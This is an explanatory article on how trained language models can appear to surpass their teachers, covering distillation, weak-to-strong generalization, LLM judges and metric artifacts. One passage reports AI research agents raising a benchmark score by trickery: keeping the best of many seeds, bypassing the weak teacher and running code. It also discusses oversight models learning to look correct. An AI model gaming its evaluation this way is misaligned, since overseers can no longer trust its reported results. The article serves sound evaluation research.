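# When a trained model appears to surpass its teacher: telling real improvement from metric artifacts

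## What it means to say that a student surpasses its teacher

In machine learning, a *student* is a model in training, and its *teacher* is whatever it learns from, which may be a larger model, a smaller one, a group of people, or an earlier version of the student itself. The aim is usually to transfer the teacher's ability to the student. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, list the common uses as moving a large model's capabilities into a small one, combining several specialists in a single model, and teaching behavior that would otherwise need extra context. One would expect such a student to be slightly worse than its teacher, or at best equal to it.

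Many papers report students that score higher than their teachers. *A Stronger Teacher Within* (2026) is a recent example, in which each student learns from a teacher built from the same model. The student version of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, an open language model, averages 36.2 on mathematics tests, compared with 35.3 for its teacher. The GPT-OSS-20B student averages 59.3 against its teacher's 57.2, while the Qwen3-30B-A3B student only matches its teacher in mathematics and is slightly behind in code. The averages alone are not enough to tell whether DeepSeek's 0.9-point lead comes from better mathematics, a lucky run or a quirk of the scoring.

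### Ways of learning from a teacher

The most direct way to learn is to copy. A *demonstrator*, human or model, supplies example answers, and training pushes the student to predict them token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). Where the demonstrator is a model whose internal probabilities are available, the student can match those instead, which also tells it which alternatives the teacher rated nearly as highly. Write q(a) for the teacher's probability that the next token is a, and π(a) for the student's. The training loss is

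loss = −Σ q(a) log π(a) = H(q) + KL(q ‖ π)

H(q) measures the teacher's uncertainty, which the student cannot change. KL(q ‖ π), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, and is zero only when they are identical. A student trained perfectly on this loss therefore copies the teacher, including its errors. If a student does the task better than its teacher, it has gained something that the loss does not reward.

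A *supervisor* gives the student only a label for each input, such as "this review is positive" or "that answer is wrong", and the student learns to predict the labels. The student surpasses the supervisor if it agrees more often with *ground truth*, a standard of correctness that depends on neither of them. When there are several supervisors, "surpasses its supervisors" could mean that the student beats the blend of labels it trained on, beats the best single supervisor, or matches a student trained on correct labels. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) proves that a student can do the first without doing the second, and that neither is equivalent to the third.

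Supervisors can also rate what the student does. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), people watched pairs of video clips, one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or a video game and chose the better clip. A second network learned to predict these choices, and the student trained by trial and error to maximize the predicted approval. About an hour of human feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. The method was designed for tasks in which people can recognize good behavior but cannot necessarily demonstrate it, so it is unsurprising if the student outperforms its raters at the task itself. But the raters' judgment is still the measure of success, so a claim that the student has better *judgment* than they do needs evidence from outside the ratings.

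Papers sometimes blur that distinction, because one project can have both kinds of human teacher. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarize Reddit posts. The people who wrote the posts also wrote the demonstration summaries, and hired labelers provided the ratings. Labelers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on the ratings to the posters' own 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only imitated the posters, the figure was 43%. The smaller model therefore surpassed its demonstrators in the labelers' judgment, but the experiment did not test whether it also surpassed the labelers.

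*On-policy distillation* combines copying with rating. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* compares training methods to ways of learning chess. Imitation is like watching a grandmaster, who plays excellent moves in positions a novice seldom reaches. Ordinary reinforcement learning is like playing without a coach and hearing only who won. On-policy distillation is like playing your own game while a teacher grades every move. The student model writes an answer, and each token's score is the logarithm of the teacher's probability for it minus the logarithm of the student's. Training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. The scores are all zero when the two models agree, so the training target is again the teacher itself.

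Finally, a model can learn from its own outputs. In one version that Song and Zheng describe, a copy of the student grades the student's work on a problem. The copy can see the worked solution, but the student can't. In another version, the student learns to prefer fixed demonstrations to its previous version's answers. Successful training should make a model better than its earlier version, so saying that the student surpasses that version is a weak claim. Saying that the student surpasses its teacher is a strong claim if the student, without seeing the solution, does better than the copy that could see it.

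### Accuracy, win rates and LLM judges

*Accuracy* is the share of test questions that a model answers correctly according to ground truth. It suits arithmetic and multiple-choice questions but is of little use for summaries or advice, which have no answer key.

For those, researchers usually report a *win rate*, the share of paired comparisons in which a judge prefers one model's answer to the other's. Stiennon and colleagues' 61% is a win rate. Evenly matched models score 50% if ties count as half a win or are excluded. The figure may change with a different opponent, set of prompts or judge.

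The judge is now often an *LLM judge*, a large language model that picks the better answer or grades each one. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another, at a fraction of the cost. But when GPT-4 judged two very similar answers in both orders, its verdicts were consistent in only 65% of cases. The paper's remedy was to ask twice, swapping the order, and count a win only if the same answer won both times. GPT-4 also accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials on elementary mathematics, but in only 3 of 20 when the prompt included a reference solution. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) points out that the early studies do not establish that smaller models, run locally, judge as reliably as strong ones.

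### Weak models as stand-ins for human supervisors

Whether a student can surpass its teacher matters for *alignment*, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. Much of alignment practice depends on human raters who can tell good behavior from bad. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) study what happens when they can't. Suppose a model more capable than any person writes a million lines of complicated code. No rater can reliably tell whether the code does what the user wanted, whether it is safe to run, or whether the model's answers about it are honest. If a student can be no better than its supervision, a model trained under human oversight may learn to produce what people would mistakenly approve. But weak oversight might be enough if students reliably generalize past their supervisors' errors.

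Nobody can run that experiment directly, so Burns and colleagues proposed an analogy in which a small model plays the human. It has three steps:

1. Train a small model on correct labels. This is the weak teacher, and its accuracy is the *weak performance*.
2. Have the weak teacher label fresh examples, mistakes and all, and train a much larger model on those labels. This is the student.
3. Train the same large model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the *strong ceiling*, an estimate of what the student could have done with perfect supervision.

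When the student in step 2 does better than the weak teacher, this is called *weak-to-strong generalization*. The hope that it will occur rests on the idea that a large pretrained model may already represent the relevant concept. For example, a model that can write intricate code plausibly also represents whether the code follows its instructions, so the supervisor only needs to elicit that knowledge. In the experiments, students outperformed their teachers in nearly every setting, but the margins varied widely.

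To express the margin they defined the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (strong ceiling − weak teacher)

For example, a weak teacher might have 60% accuracy, its student 70%, and the strong ceiling 80%. The student scores 10 points above its teacher, and training on correct labels would have put it 20 points above, so its PGR is 10/20, or 0.5. The PGR would be 0 if the student only matched its teacher and 1 if it reached the ceiling.

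In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to teach a model with 14 billion parameters. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the teacher scored 64.7%, the student 77.9% and the ceiling 93.4%, so the performance gap recovered (PGR) was 13.2/28.7, or 0.46. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, one training method left the student at 62.2%, below its teacher's 64.9%. With a ceiling of 89.9%, the PGR was −0.11. A PGR above zero means that the student scored higher than its teacher, but the same PGR can reflect different margins depending on the ceiling, which makes PGRs hard to compare across experiments.

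Burns and colleagues acknowledge that the analogy has limits. Future models, having trained on so much human text, will probably be very good at predicting what people think, so they may copy human errors more readily than today's large models copy the errors of small ones. Today's models have also trained on a great deal of human-level work on the test tasks, whereas superhuman knowledge may never appear in any training text. Both differences would make the experiments look more encouraging than the real situation. The experimenters also have the correct labels, so they can check whether the student really improved. People overseeing a superhuman model would often have no such labels, and if they mistook an artifact for an improvement, they might trust a system that had only become better at appearing correct.

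### Three questions behind one score

A report that a student beat its teacher conflates three questions. The first is whether the difference is real, meaning that it would recur with a new test set and a new training run. The second is whether the difference is in the property the claim names. The third is whether the teacher's supervision caused it.

*Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) shows why one has to ask whether a difference is real. The method taught a model to summarize from only 100 samples of written human feedback, and evaluators preferred its summaries to human ones 51.0% of the time, give or take 5.0 points. That range includes 50%, so the result supports the paper's description of the summaries as "on par" with human ones, but not a claim that the model surpassed people.

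A real difference between student and teacher may concern a property other than the one of interest. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained open models on ChatGPT's outputs and had about 70 crowd workers compare the results with ChatGPT's own answers to 255 prompts. The workers rated some 70% of the imitators' answers as equal or better. Because that figure includes ties, ChatGPT could still have won more comparisons than it lost: twenty wins, fifty ties and thirty losses for the imitators would also give 70%. In tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, models trained on broad samples of ChatGPT's output did no better than the untuned models, and in places did worse. The imitators had learned a confident, well-organized style, and workers without special knowledge missed the errors in their answers. The workers'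 ratings therefore did not show that the imitators were as capable as ChatGPT. Imitation did raise factual accuracy considerably when the training data was a narrow set of factual questions resembling the test.

The cause of an improvement is the hardest of the three to establish. In *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?*, Ding and Zhang (2026) examined the scores teachers gave to a student's final answers in mathematics. The scores from a 4-billion-parameter teacher discouraged correct answers or encouraged incorrect ones 30.6% of the time. Those from a 235-billion-parameter teacher did so 50.6% of the time, no better than chance. Training only on responses with these misdirected scores helped the student about as much as training on all responses. Ding and Zhang then removed the teacher and applied one fixed penalty to the fifth of the tokens to which the student had assigned the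 lowest probability. The student improved roughly as much as it had under the 4-billion-parameter teacher. Someone who only compared the student before and after training would have attributed that gain to the teacher.

Teachers can still contribute to a student's improvement. *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026) compared a teacher trained by the same recipe as the student with one that had gone through further reinforcement learning. The further-trained teacher helped even on problems it could not solve, while the same-recipe teacher did not help even on problems it could. If teachers contributed nothing, the two should have had the same effect. Ding and Zhang's control shows that a gain of that size need not come from a teacher, not that it never does. Both experiments count against the assumption that students improve because their teachers know the right answers.

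Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes a project that raised all three questions. Nine AI agents searched for training methods that would raise PGR for one pair of small models. They reached 0.97 in five days, whereas two human researchers had reached 0.23 after a week of tuning. But *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical account by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, lists tricks that some agents used to raise the score. One was to train with many random seeds and keep the highest-scoring model, so part of the gain was noise. Another, on mathematics problems, was to ignore the weak teacher and choose the most common answer. On coding problems, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked, so the score no longer measured anything the student had learned. Anthropic disqualified the entries in which it detected such tricks. The best legitimate method carried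 over to new data, with a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model, it added half a point, which was within the noise.

Even when no agent cheats, an evaluation can go wrong through a *metric artifact*, which is a difference in score that does not reflect a difference in the property the score is meant to measure. Four kinds of artifact matter most here.

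- **Refusals.** If a test counts declined requests as failures, a student that refuses less often than its teacher will score higher without being any more capable.
- **Length and style.** Human and LLM judges often favor long, well-formatted answers, so a student can win comparisons by writing more.
- **Judge bias.** An LLM judge may favor answers that resemble its own, including those of a student trained on data from the judge or a close relative.
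- **Chance and selection.** Among many runs, checkpoints and tests, some will put the student ahead by luck, and those are the ones that people tend to report.

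## How a student can really become better than its teacher

The copying loss does not reward a student for surpassing its teacher, so any extra ability must come from another source. Errors in the teacher's examples can cancel out, and the student may already know things that the teacher does not. Some methods also deliberately push the student past its teacher. Reward extrapolation, for example, gives the teacher's scores extra weight. These sources leave traces that a metric artifact would not. For instance, a lead that comes from errors cancelling out should shrink when the teachers' errors become more alike.

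### Averaging out errors

Suppose 11 people answer a yes-or-no question. Each is right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right whenever at least six of them are:

P(majority right) = Σ C(11, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(11−k) ≈ 0.75, summing over k = 6 to 11

C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of 11. The majority vote is right about 75% of the time, although no voter is right more than 60% of the time. If all 11 made the same mistakes, the majority would be right 60% of the time. If each voter were right 40% of the time, the majority would be right 25% of the time, because a vote amplifies whichever answer is more common.

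A student that learns from many people's examples can end up taking such a vote, as Zhang, Zhu and colleagues show in *Transcendence* (2024). A student that fits the examples perfectly gives each answer the average of the probabilities with which the different people would give it. Drawing answers at random from this average amounts to picking a person at random each time and answering as they would. The student's expected score is then the average of theirs, which cannot exceed the best person's. (The proof assumes that everyone is equally likely to have answered any given question.)

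To do better, the student has to favor its most likely answer. A setting called *temperature*, written τ, controls how strongly it does so. The student raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose that in a chess position 60% of players find the good move and 40% blunder. At a temperature of 1, the student blunders 40% of the time, just as the players do. At 0.5 it blunders 31% of the time, and at 0.1 less than 2%. Near zero it always plays the most popular move, the one a majority vote would choose.

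Zhang and colleagues tested this by training small language models on text records of games from the chess website Lichess. Each model's training data included only players rated at or below a cap of 1000, 1300 or 1500. The researchers gave the models neither a board nor the rules. Each model then played 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish, set to three strengths whose Lichess ratings the researchers had already estimated. At a temperature of 0.001, the models with caps of 1000 and 1300 both reached ratings of around 1500. The uncertainty in the engine's own ratings was 45 to 59 points, much smaller than either gain. At a temperature of 1, neither model surpassed its cap.

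The improvement came mostly from a few moments in each game. Zhang and colleagues used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each move. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the 1000-cap model's average chance of winning by only 2.15 percentage points, from 37.8% to just under 40%, but raised it by more than 5 points in some positions. This is consistent with weak players playing sensibly until they make a serious mistake. If players make different mistakes, the most popular move is usually not a blunder.

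Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model with the 1500 cap failed to surpass its players because its training games were too uniform. A 1000-rated player may resemble a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but a 1500-rated player may not resemble a 2000-rated player in the same way. In positions common enough to compare, moves did vary less as the cap rose from 1000 to 1300 to 1500. However, the comparison leaves out most middle-game positions because they occur only once. A simpler explanation, which would account for all three results, is that a network of this size, playing without a board, might not get much beyond 1500 whoever teaches it. Training a larger network on the same games would help to distinguish between these explanations.

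If averaging explains a student's lead, the lead should shrink as the temperature rises and as the teachers' errors become more alike. It should also not exceed the lead of an explicit vote among the teachers. A judge's bias toward long answers would not make the lead depend on how much the teachers disagreed. If there is only one teacher, one can also run it at the student's temperature. If the lead disappears, the two models differed in how they chose their answers rather than in what they had learned.

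Voting can also raise scores without a teacher, so some agents in Anthropic's automated research could ignore the weak teacher and pick the most common answer. But voting only removes errors, and Zhang and colleagues stress that their results are not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond any human expert.

### Knowledge the student already had

Weak-to-strong experiments usually have a single teacher, so other teachers can't outvote its errors. The errors can still cancel if they are random from one example to the next, because the student is trained to fit a rule to all the labels and random errors follow no rule. Burns and colleagues tested this on science questions, using simple classifiers in place of full models. In one test, the teacher had only some of the information available to the student, so the student could reproduce all the teacher's errors, and it barely improved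 on the teacher. In another, they randomly flipped correct labels until the labels were exactly as inaccurate as the teacher's, and the student became far more accurate than its labels. When they added random errors to the labels of a teacher whose own errors the student could reproduce, the student removed the added errors but kept the teacher's systematic ones, so it ended up about as accurate as the teacher.

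A real weak teacher's errors are mostly systematic. It fails on questions that are hard for a small model, and a student could learn to fail on them too. Burns and colleagues hoped that the weak labels would instead draw out what the large model already represents. They tested this on models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. The tasks were 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions (on ethics, common sense, sentiment and other subjects), chess puzzles in which the model had to find the best move, and *reward modeling*. In reward modeling, a model predicts which of two answers a person would prefer, which was the job of the second network in Christiano and colleagues' experiments. The reward-modeling data came from the training of ChatGPT.

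| Task | PGR with plain training on weak labels | Most successful remedy |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | Above 0.2 even with very weak teachers; often above 0.5 for the largest students | Confidence loss: from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 with the smallest teacher and largest student |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest teachers; above 0.4 when teacher and student were close in size | Teaching through a chain of intermediate-sized models, which helped the largest students most |
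| Reward modeling | Usually about 0.1; almost never above 0.2 | Extra training on the text of the answers, without the preferences: a further 0.1 to 0.2 |

Larger students recovered more of the gap on the language tasks, but in chess, larger students of the same teacher recovered less. Reward modeling, the closest of the three to how companies align chatbots, had the poorest results. Burns and colleagues could not explain why, and concluded that training on human feedback will probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

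The *confidence loss* lets the student overrule its teacher. For a yes-or-no question, let w be the teacher's probability of "yes" and f the student's. Let f̂ be the student's own answer rounded to 0 or 1. Instead of training f towards w, the method trains it towards a blend:

target = (1 − α) × w + α × f̂

The weight α starts at 0 and rises over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students. Suppose the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the student leans towards "yes", which is rounded to 1. At the start the target is 0.3, so training pushes the student towards "no". Once α reaches 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so training strengthens the student's "yes". This helps only if the student tends to be right when the two disagree. With smaller students, the method did slightly worse than plain training. It also needs a rounding cutoff that matches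 how common each answer is, so it is practical only when there are few possible answers.

If the student is drawing on its own knowledge, its improvement should be concentrated on the questions its teacher gets wrong. We can check this by counting how often the two agree. A student that never repeated its teacher's errors could agree with it only where the teacher was right, so their agreement could not exceed the teacher's accuracy. Under plain training, agreement often exceeded that limit, which means that students copied some of the errors. But larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, although they had more capacity for copying. The confidence loss reduced the copying further. In a handful of settings, the student matched the correct answers more often than the labels it had trained on. These tests measure accuracy against an answer key, so a judge's preferences cannot explain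 the pattern.

Copying also increased with training. When the student was much larger than its teacher, its accuracy on reward modeling often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data. On the language tasks, stopping at the best point would have added about 0.15 to the PGR. That gain shows how much was lost by training too long, but finding the best point requires the correct answers, so the method can't be used in practice.

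Another prediction is that the knowledge should be accessible without the weak teacher. On seven of the language tasks, Burns and colleagues put five correctly answered examples in the prompt instead of training the model. For the largest models, this often worked about as well as training on correct labels. In chess, however, the models had seen many games in pretraining and could solve some puzzles without further training, and some students of very weak teachers did worse after training than before it. Such a student can outscore its teacher and still have lost ability by learning from it. Comparing the student with its earlier version would reveal this loss, but PGR would not.

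#### Two tests of the analogy

Burns and colleagues also tested the two limits of their analogy with human supervision. One is *pretraining leakage*, the students' exposure during pretraining to human-level work on the test tasks. Simple science questions like those in the test were very likely in the pretraining data in some form. To avoid this, the researchers used an image-recognition student, DINO, which had learned from images without labels. The teacher was AlexNet, a much older network with 56.6% accuracy. The student reached 64.2%, and the same model trained on correct labels reached 74.9%, for a PGR of 0.42. So a student can surpass its teacher without having seen labels for the task in pretraining. The experiment does not measure how much leakage inflated the language results.

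The other is *imitation saliency*, or how readily the student can represent what its teacher would say, which is likely to be greater in future models. To simulate this, Burns and colleagues added a sentence to every question stating the weak teacher's opinion, which made copying trivial. The average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002, and with the confidence loss it fell from around 0.8 to 0.05. I think this is the most worrying result in the paper for anyone who hopes that human supervision will generalize in the same way. It is an extreme case, since a real overseer's opinion would not appear in every question, but a model that predicts people well could work out the opinion itself.

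### Complementary knowledge

So far the teacher has contributed little beyond pointing out the task. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) argue in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that it contributes more. They ask how a student that is right 60% of the time can learn from a teacher that is right 70% of the time and end up at 75%. This seems impossible if one thinks of ability as a single number.

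Suppose a teacher answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, a student answers 60, and their errors are independent. Both are right on 42 questions, only the teacher on 28, only the student on 18, and neither on 12, so at least one of them is right on 88. To reach 75 by combining their knowledge, the student has to keep the 42 and get 33 of the 46 questions that only one of them answered correctly. If the teacher were instead right on every question the student got right, at least one of them would be right on only 70, and combining their knowledge could not produce 75.

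The puzzle's numbers are hypothetical, but Goel and colleagues measured something similar. They paired four small teacher models with three larger students and trained the students with the confidence loss on 15 of Burns and colleagues' language tasks. On average, the students started at 75.1% accuracy, while the teachers, already trained on the tasks, scored 79.2%. The students reached 82.5% after training on the teachers' labels, compared with 86.3% when trained on correct labels.

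Goel and colleagues also measured how similar each student and teacher were before training, based on how much more often the two gave the same answers than expected from their accuracies alone. Students gained more from teachers that were less like them, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain. The correlation weakened to −0.35 after adjusting for the difference in accuracy between the two models, so that difference accounted for much of the original relationship. The remaining correlation was still statistically significant, and similarity can be measured before training begins. They acknowledge that this does not prove that dissimilarity causes the gain, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar without also changing its abilities.

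To separate what the student already knew from what it learned, Goel and colleagues sorted the test questions by whether the teacher and a student trained on correct labels could answer them. On questions that the teacher got wrong but the student trained on correct labels got right, the weakly taught student was right 71.9% of the time. It cannot have copied those answers from the teacher. On questions where the reverse was true, it was right 42.2% of the time. The researchers attribute all of this second figure to knowledge passed on by the teacher, which seems too strong. Two training runs of the same model will differ on borderline questions, so a second student trained on correct labels would also get some of these right. Only the weakly taught student's margin over that second student would be evidence of transfer.

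If teachers do pass on knowledge, a student could score above the strong ceiling, which is the accuracy of the student trained on correct labels. In these experiments, either the teacher or this student, or both, answered 89.2% of questions correctly, about three points more than the student alone. A student that answered correctly whenever either of them did would have a PGR above 1.

### How disagreement can measure improvement

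Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that under certain conditions a student improves on its teacher by at least as much as it disagrees with it. They call the disagreement that remains after training the *misfit*. With error and misfit both measured as average squared differences, the result is

student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit

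Suppose two houses are each worth 5 (in hundreds of thousands of dollars). The teacher values them at 4 and 8, so its squared errors are 1 and 9, with an average of 5. The student can't distinguish the houses, so it must give both the same price. The price that best fits the teacher's labels is 6, which gives the student an average squared error of 1. The student does better because it can't reproduce the teacher's inconsistency. It differs from the teacher by 2 on each house, so the misfit is 4, and the student's error is the teacher's error minus the misfit (5 − 4 = 1).

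The proof is a version of Pythagoras' theorem. We can picture everything the student could learn as a floor, with the truth as a point on it and the teacher as a point above it. Training takes the student to the point on the floor closest to the teacher, which is directly below it. The line from teacher to student then meets the line from student to truth at a right angle, so the squared distance from teacher to truth is the sum of the other two squared distances.

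The theorem requires four conditions. The truth must lie on the floor, meaning that the student could represent it exactly. The floor must be *convex*, meaning that any blend of two rules the student could learn is another rule it could learn. This holds if training adjusts only the last, linear layer of a network, but generally not if it adjusts the whole network. The student must also find the point on the floor closest to the teacher, and error must be measured as squared error, not as the share of wrong answers. Charikar and colleagues also prove a looser version for students that can only approximate the truth and have limited data, with added error terms that shrink as the approximation improves and the data grow.

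One can calculate the misfit without any correct answers, but it cannot by itself prove that the student improved. Suppose the houses are really worth 4 and 8. The teacher is now perfect, the student still predicts 6 for both, and the misfit is still 4, but this time it measures the damage done by training. The two cases differ in whether the student can represent the truth, and checking that requires some correct answers. The theorem is more useful where an answer key exists, because one can then compare the gain with the misfit. In Charikar and colleagues' own experiments, the two were close. A reported gain with almost no misfit would be suspect, since a student that gives nearly the same answers as its teacher has little room to be better.

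The theorem does not explain why a student would be better placed than its teacher. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) works out three possible reasons in simple mathematical models.

The least impressive way a student can become better is that its teacher was badly trained. In *ridge regression*, a model fits a linear rule with a penalty on large coefficients, which discourages it from fitting noise. The best penalty for Moniri and Hassani's teacher is known to be the noise variance times the number of inputs divided by the number of examples. With a noise variance of 1, 500 inputs and 2,000 examples, that is 0.25. A teacher with a smaller penalty fits some of the noise, and a student with its own penalty can remove part of it. If the teacher's penalty is 0.25 or more, no student of the same kind can beat it. The control is to tune the teacher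 properly and check whether the student still does better.

A student can outperform even a well-tuned teacher if its pretraining has captured which directions matter for the task. Moniri and Hassani model this as a lighter regularization penalty along one such learned direction. The benefit grows as that direction gets closer to the true one, but if the two are only weakly related, the student never matches the teacher.

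Their last model resembles Goel and colleagues' idea of complementary knowledge. The task has an easy part specific to it and a hard part common to many tasks. Their example is holding a conversation in an unfamiliar language, which takes vocabulary and grammar (the easy part) and logical reasoning (the hard part). The teacher learns only the easy part, but the student already has the hard part from pretraining. They prove that one step of training on the teacher's labels is enough for the student to start learning the easy part while keeping the hard one. Too much training could make the student forget what it knew, which fits the decline Burns and colleagues saw in students trained too long.

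### When the student does worse

All of this assumes that the teacher labels the kind of data it learned from. People supervising an advanced model may have to judge work that is both difficult and unfamiliar. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka et al., 2025) studied this problem by training a weak teacher on one kind of data and having it label another. The teacher was AlexNet and the student was DINO. With ordinary photographs throughout, the student scored 66.8%, compared with 54.9% for its teacher. When the same teacher labeled 19 kinds of corrupted photographs, the student did worse than the teacher on 11 of them.

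Other shifts did less harm. The table gives average accuracies for plain training on weak labels.

| Data the teacher labeled | Teacher | Student | Student trained on correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs (no shift) | 54.9% | 66.8% | 74.5% |
| Wildlife photographs from new camera locations | 43.8% | 46.8% | 94.8% |
| Tissue images from new hospitals | 66.9% | 67.8% | 97.9% |
| Satellite images from a different period | 26.2% | 25.7% | 59.7% |

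Only the satellite student scored below its teacher, by half a point. But the students of the wildlife and hospital teachers gained at most three points over their teachers, while training on correct labels would have gained them more than 30. Language models did better in one test, which used reviews by customers whose writing the teacher had not seen. A 14-billion-parameter student scored 71.0% and its teacher 66.3%, a difference of about half the possible gain.

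Jeon and colleagues found that teachers trained from different random starting points varied much more in accuracy on unfamiliar data than on familiar data. Their remedy is to use several teachers and adjust the weight given to each during training. With three teachers, this raised the satellite student to 29.5%. In most cases the most accurate teacher received the most weight, although the method had no access to the correct labels. This is weighted voting again, and it still depends on some of the teachers being reliable.

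The student's pretraining matters as much as the teacher's. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated the weak-to-strong experiment on copies of two language models saved at successive stages of pretraining, 154 of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B. Models with about a billion parameters served as teachers, and the task was to predict which answers people would find more helpful or less harmful. Students from the earliest stages failed to surpass their teachers, but those from later stages succeeded, with accuracy rising and then leveling off as pretraining progressed. A student's final accuracy also tracked how easily a linear classifier could identify the right answer from the student's internal activations before it was trained on the teacher's labels. For Pythia on the harmlessness data, that measure accounted for about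 90% of the variation in final accuracy.

This is what one would expect if students improve by drawing on knowledge from pretraining. But pretraining may not be the "essential prerequisite" that Yao and colleagues call it. They trained only a linear layer on top of a frozen model, so a student from early in pretraining had few useful features to work with, regardless of who labeled its data. Their mathematical argument concerns tasks so hard that a randomly initialized student fails even with correct labels, and they acknowledge other theoretical work in which students surpass their teachers without pretraining. Moniri and Hassani's student with a badly tuned teacher is one such case. Still, the experiment suggests a useful way to test any claim that a language model surpassed its teacher by drawing on knowledge from pretraining. Researchers can train a checkpoint from early in the same model's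 pretraining on the same labels. If it has the same lead over the teacher, prior knowledge is not the explanation.

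## Choosing fair comparisons

Before interpreting a student's lead over its teacher, it is worth testing several other models, including an early pretraining checkpoint. The table lists five more. Each can rule out an explanation for the lead that the student's and teacher's scores alone leave open.

| Comparison | What it can rule out |
|---|---|
| The untrained student with a good prompt | Training only taught the expected answer format, or brought out an ability that a better prompt would also have brought out |
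| The same student trained on correct answers (the strong ceiling) | The student would have done better without the teacher |
| The teacher after equal further training | The teacher was behind only because its own training stopped early |
| The student trained to copy the strongest model involved | The improvement came from that model's ability and not from the training method |
| The student trained on random or wrong labels | Any training of this kind would have raised the score, whatever the labels |

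People supervising a model more capable than themselves would have to make some of these comparisons beforehand, on tasks that they can still check.

### Reward extrapolation and an undertrained teacher

Ordinary on-policy distillation trains a student to match its teacher. *Learning beyond Teacher* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ExOPD, a method that aims to move the student beyond its teacher. The teacher is a copy of the student that has gone through reinforcement learning, so the difference between the two models' probabilities shows what that training changed. ExOPD makes the same change in the student and then continues in the same direction.

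During training, the student earns a reward for writing what the teacher favors more than the original model did, and pays a penalty for moving away from the original model. Ordinary distillation weights the reward and the penalty equally. ExOPD multiplies the reward by a factor λ greater than 1. The probabilities that best satisfy this objective are

π(a) ∝ q(a) × (q(a) / r(a))^(λ − 1)

Here q(a) is the teacher's probability of giving answer a, r(a) is the student's probability before training, and π(a) is its probability afterwards. The sign ∝ means the results still need rescaling to add up to 1. Suppose the original model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 40% of the time and the teacher 60%. The target is 60% when λ = 1, matching the teacher, and about 65% when λ = 1.25. If reinforcement learning had moved the teacher towards a mistake, ExOPD would exaggerate the mistake in the same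 way.

The student was Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, with its "thinking" mode (long reasoning before the answer) switched off. The teacher model for mathematics was the same model after 500 steps of reinforcement learning. Yang and colleagues averaged accuracy over four competition tests, with 32 attempts at each problem.

| Model | Average accuracy in mathematics |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 15.4% |
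| Teacher | 46.0% |
| Teacher after 100 more steps of reinforcement learning | 46.9% |
| Student after 50 steps of ordinary on-policy distillation | 46.5% |
| Student after 50 steps of ExOPD | 48.0% |

The student leads its teacher by 2.0 points, but it leads the teacher trained for another 100 steps by only 1.1. Even this smaller lead may overstate the student's advantage, because 100 steps is a short extension. Yang and colleagues report in an appendix that the teacher reached 51.9% after 1,200 steps, well above the first ExOPD student. A new student of this better teacher scored 52.2%, a lead of 0.3 points. Between steps 500 and 1,200, the teacher gained about 0.8 points per 100 steps, almost as fast as in the short extension, so the first teacher was still far from its limit.

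ExOPD may still be a way to gain another point or two with little extra training once a teacher exists, since it took only 50 steps. But the paper describes a student that can "surpass the teacher's performance boundary", which suggests more than that, and in mathematics most of the student's lead depended on where the teacher's training had stopped. The code results are better for the method, since the student led the first teacher by 0.9 points and the longer-trained one by 1.2.

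Yang and colleagues chose λ by trying values from 0 to 1.5 on the same tests that supplied the headline scores, which makes small leads harder to interpret. Only two of those values were above 1, so the choice probably did not inflate the result much, but a lead of 0.3 points is small enough for even slight inflation to matter. They then kept λ at 1.25 for other students without further tuning. With a 30-billion-parameter teacher, a 1.7-billion-parameter student averaged 25.4% under ExOPD and 23.1% under ordinary distillation. That is better evidence that extrapolation helps, although this student remained far below its teacher's 59.7%.

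Answers also grew longer as λ rose. Unlike some judges, an answer key does not reward length itself, but a longer answer gives the model more room to reason and takes more compute to generate. A comparison at equal average length would show how much of the lead came from the extra reasoning.

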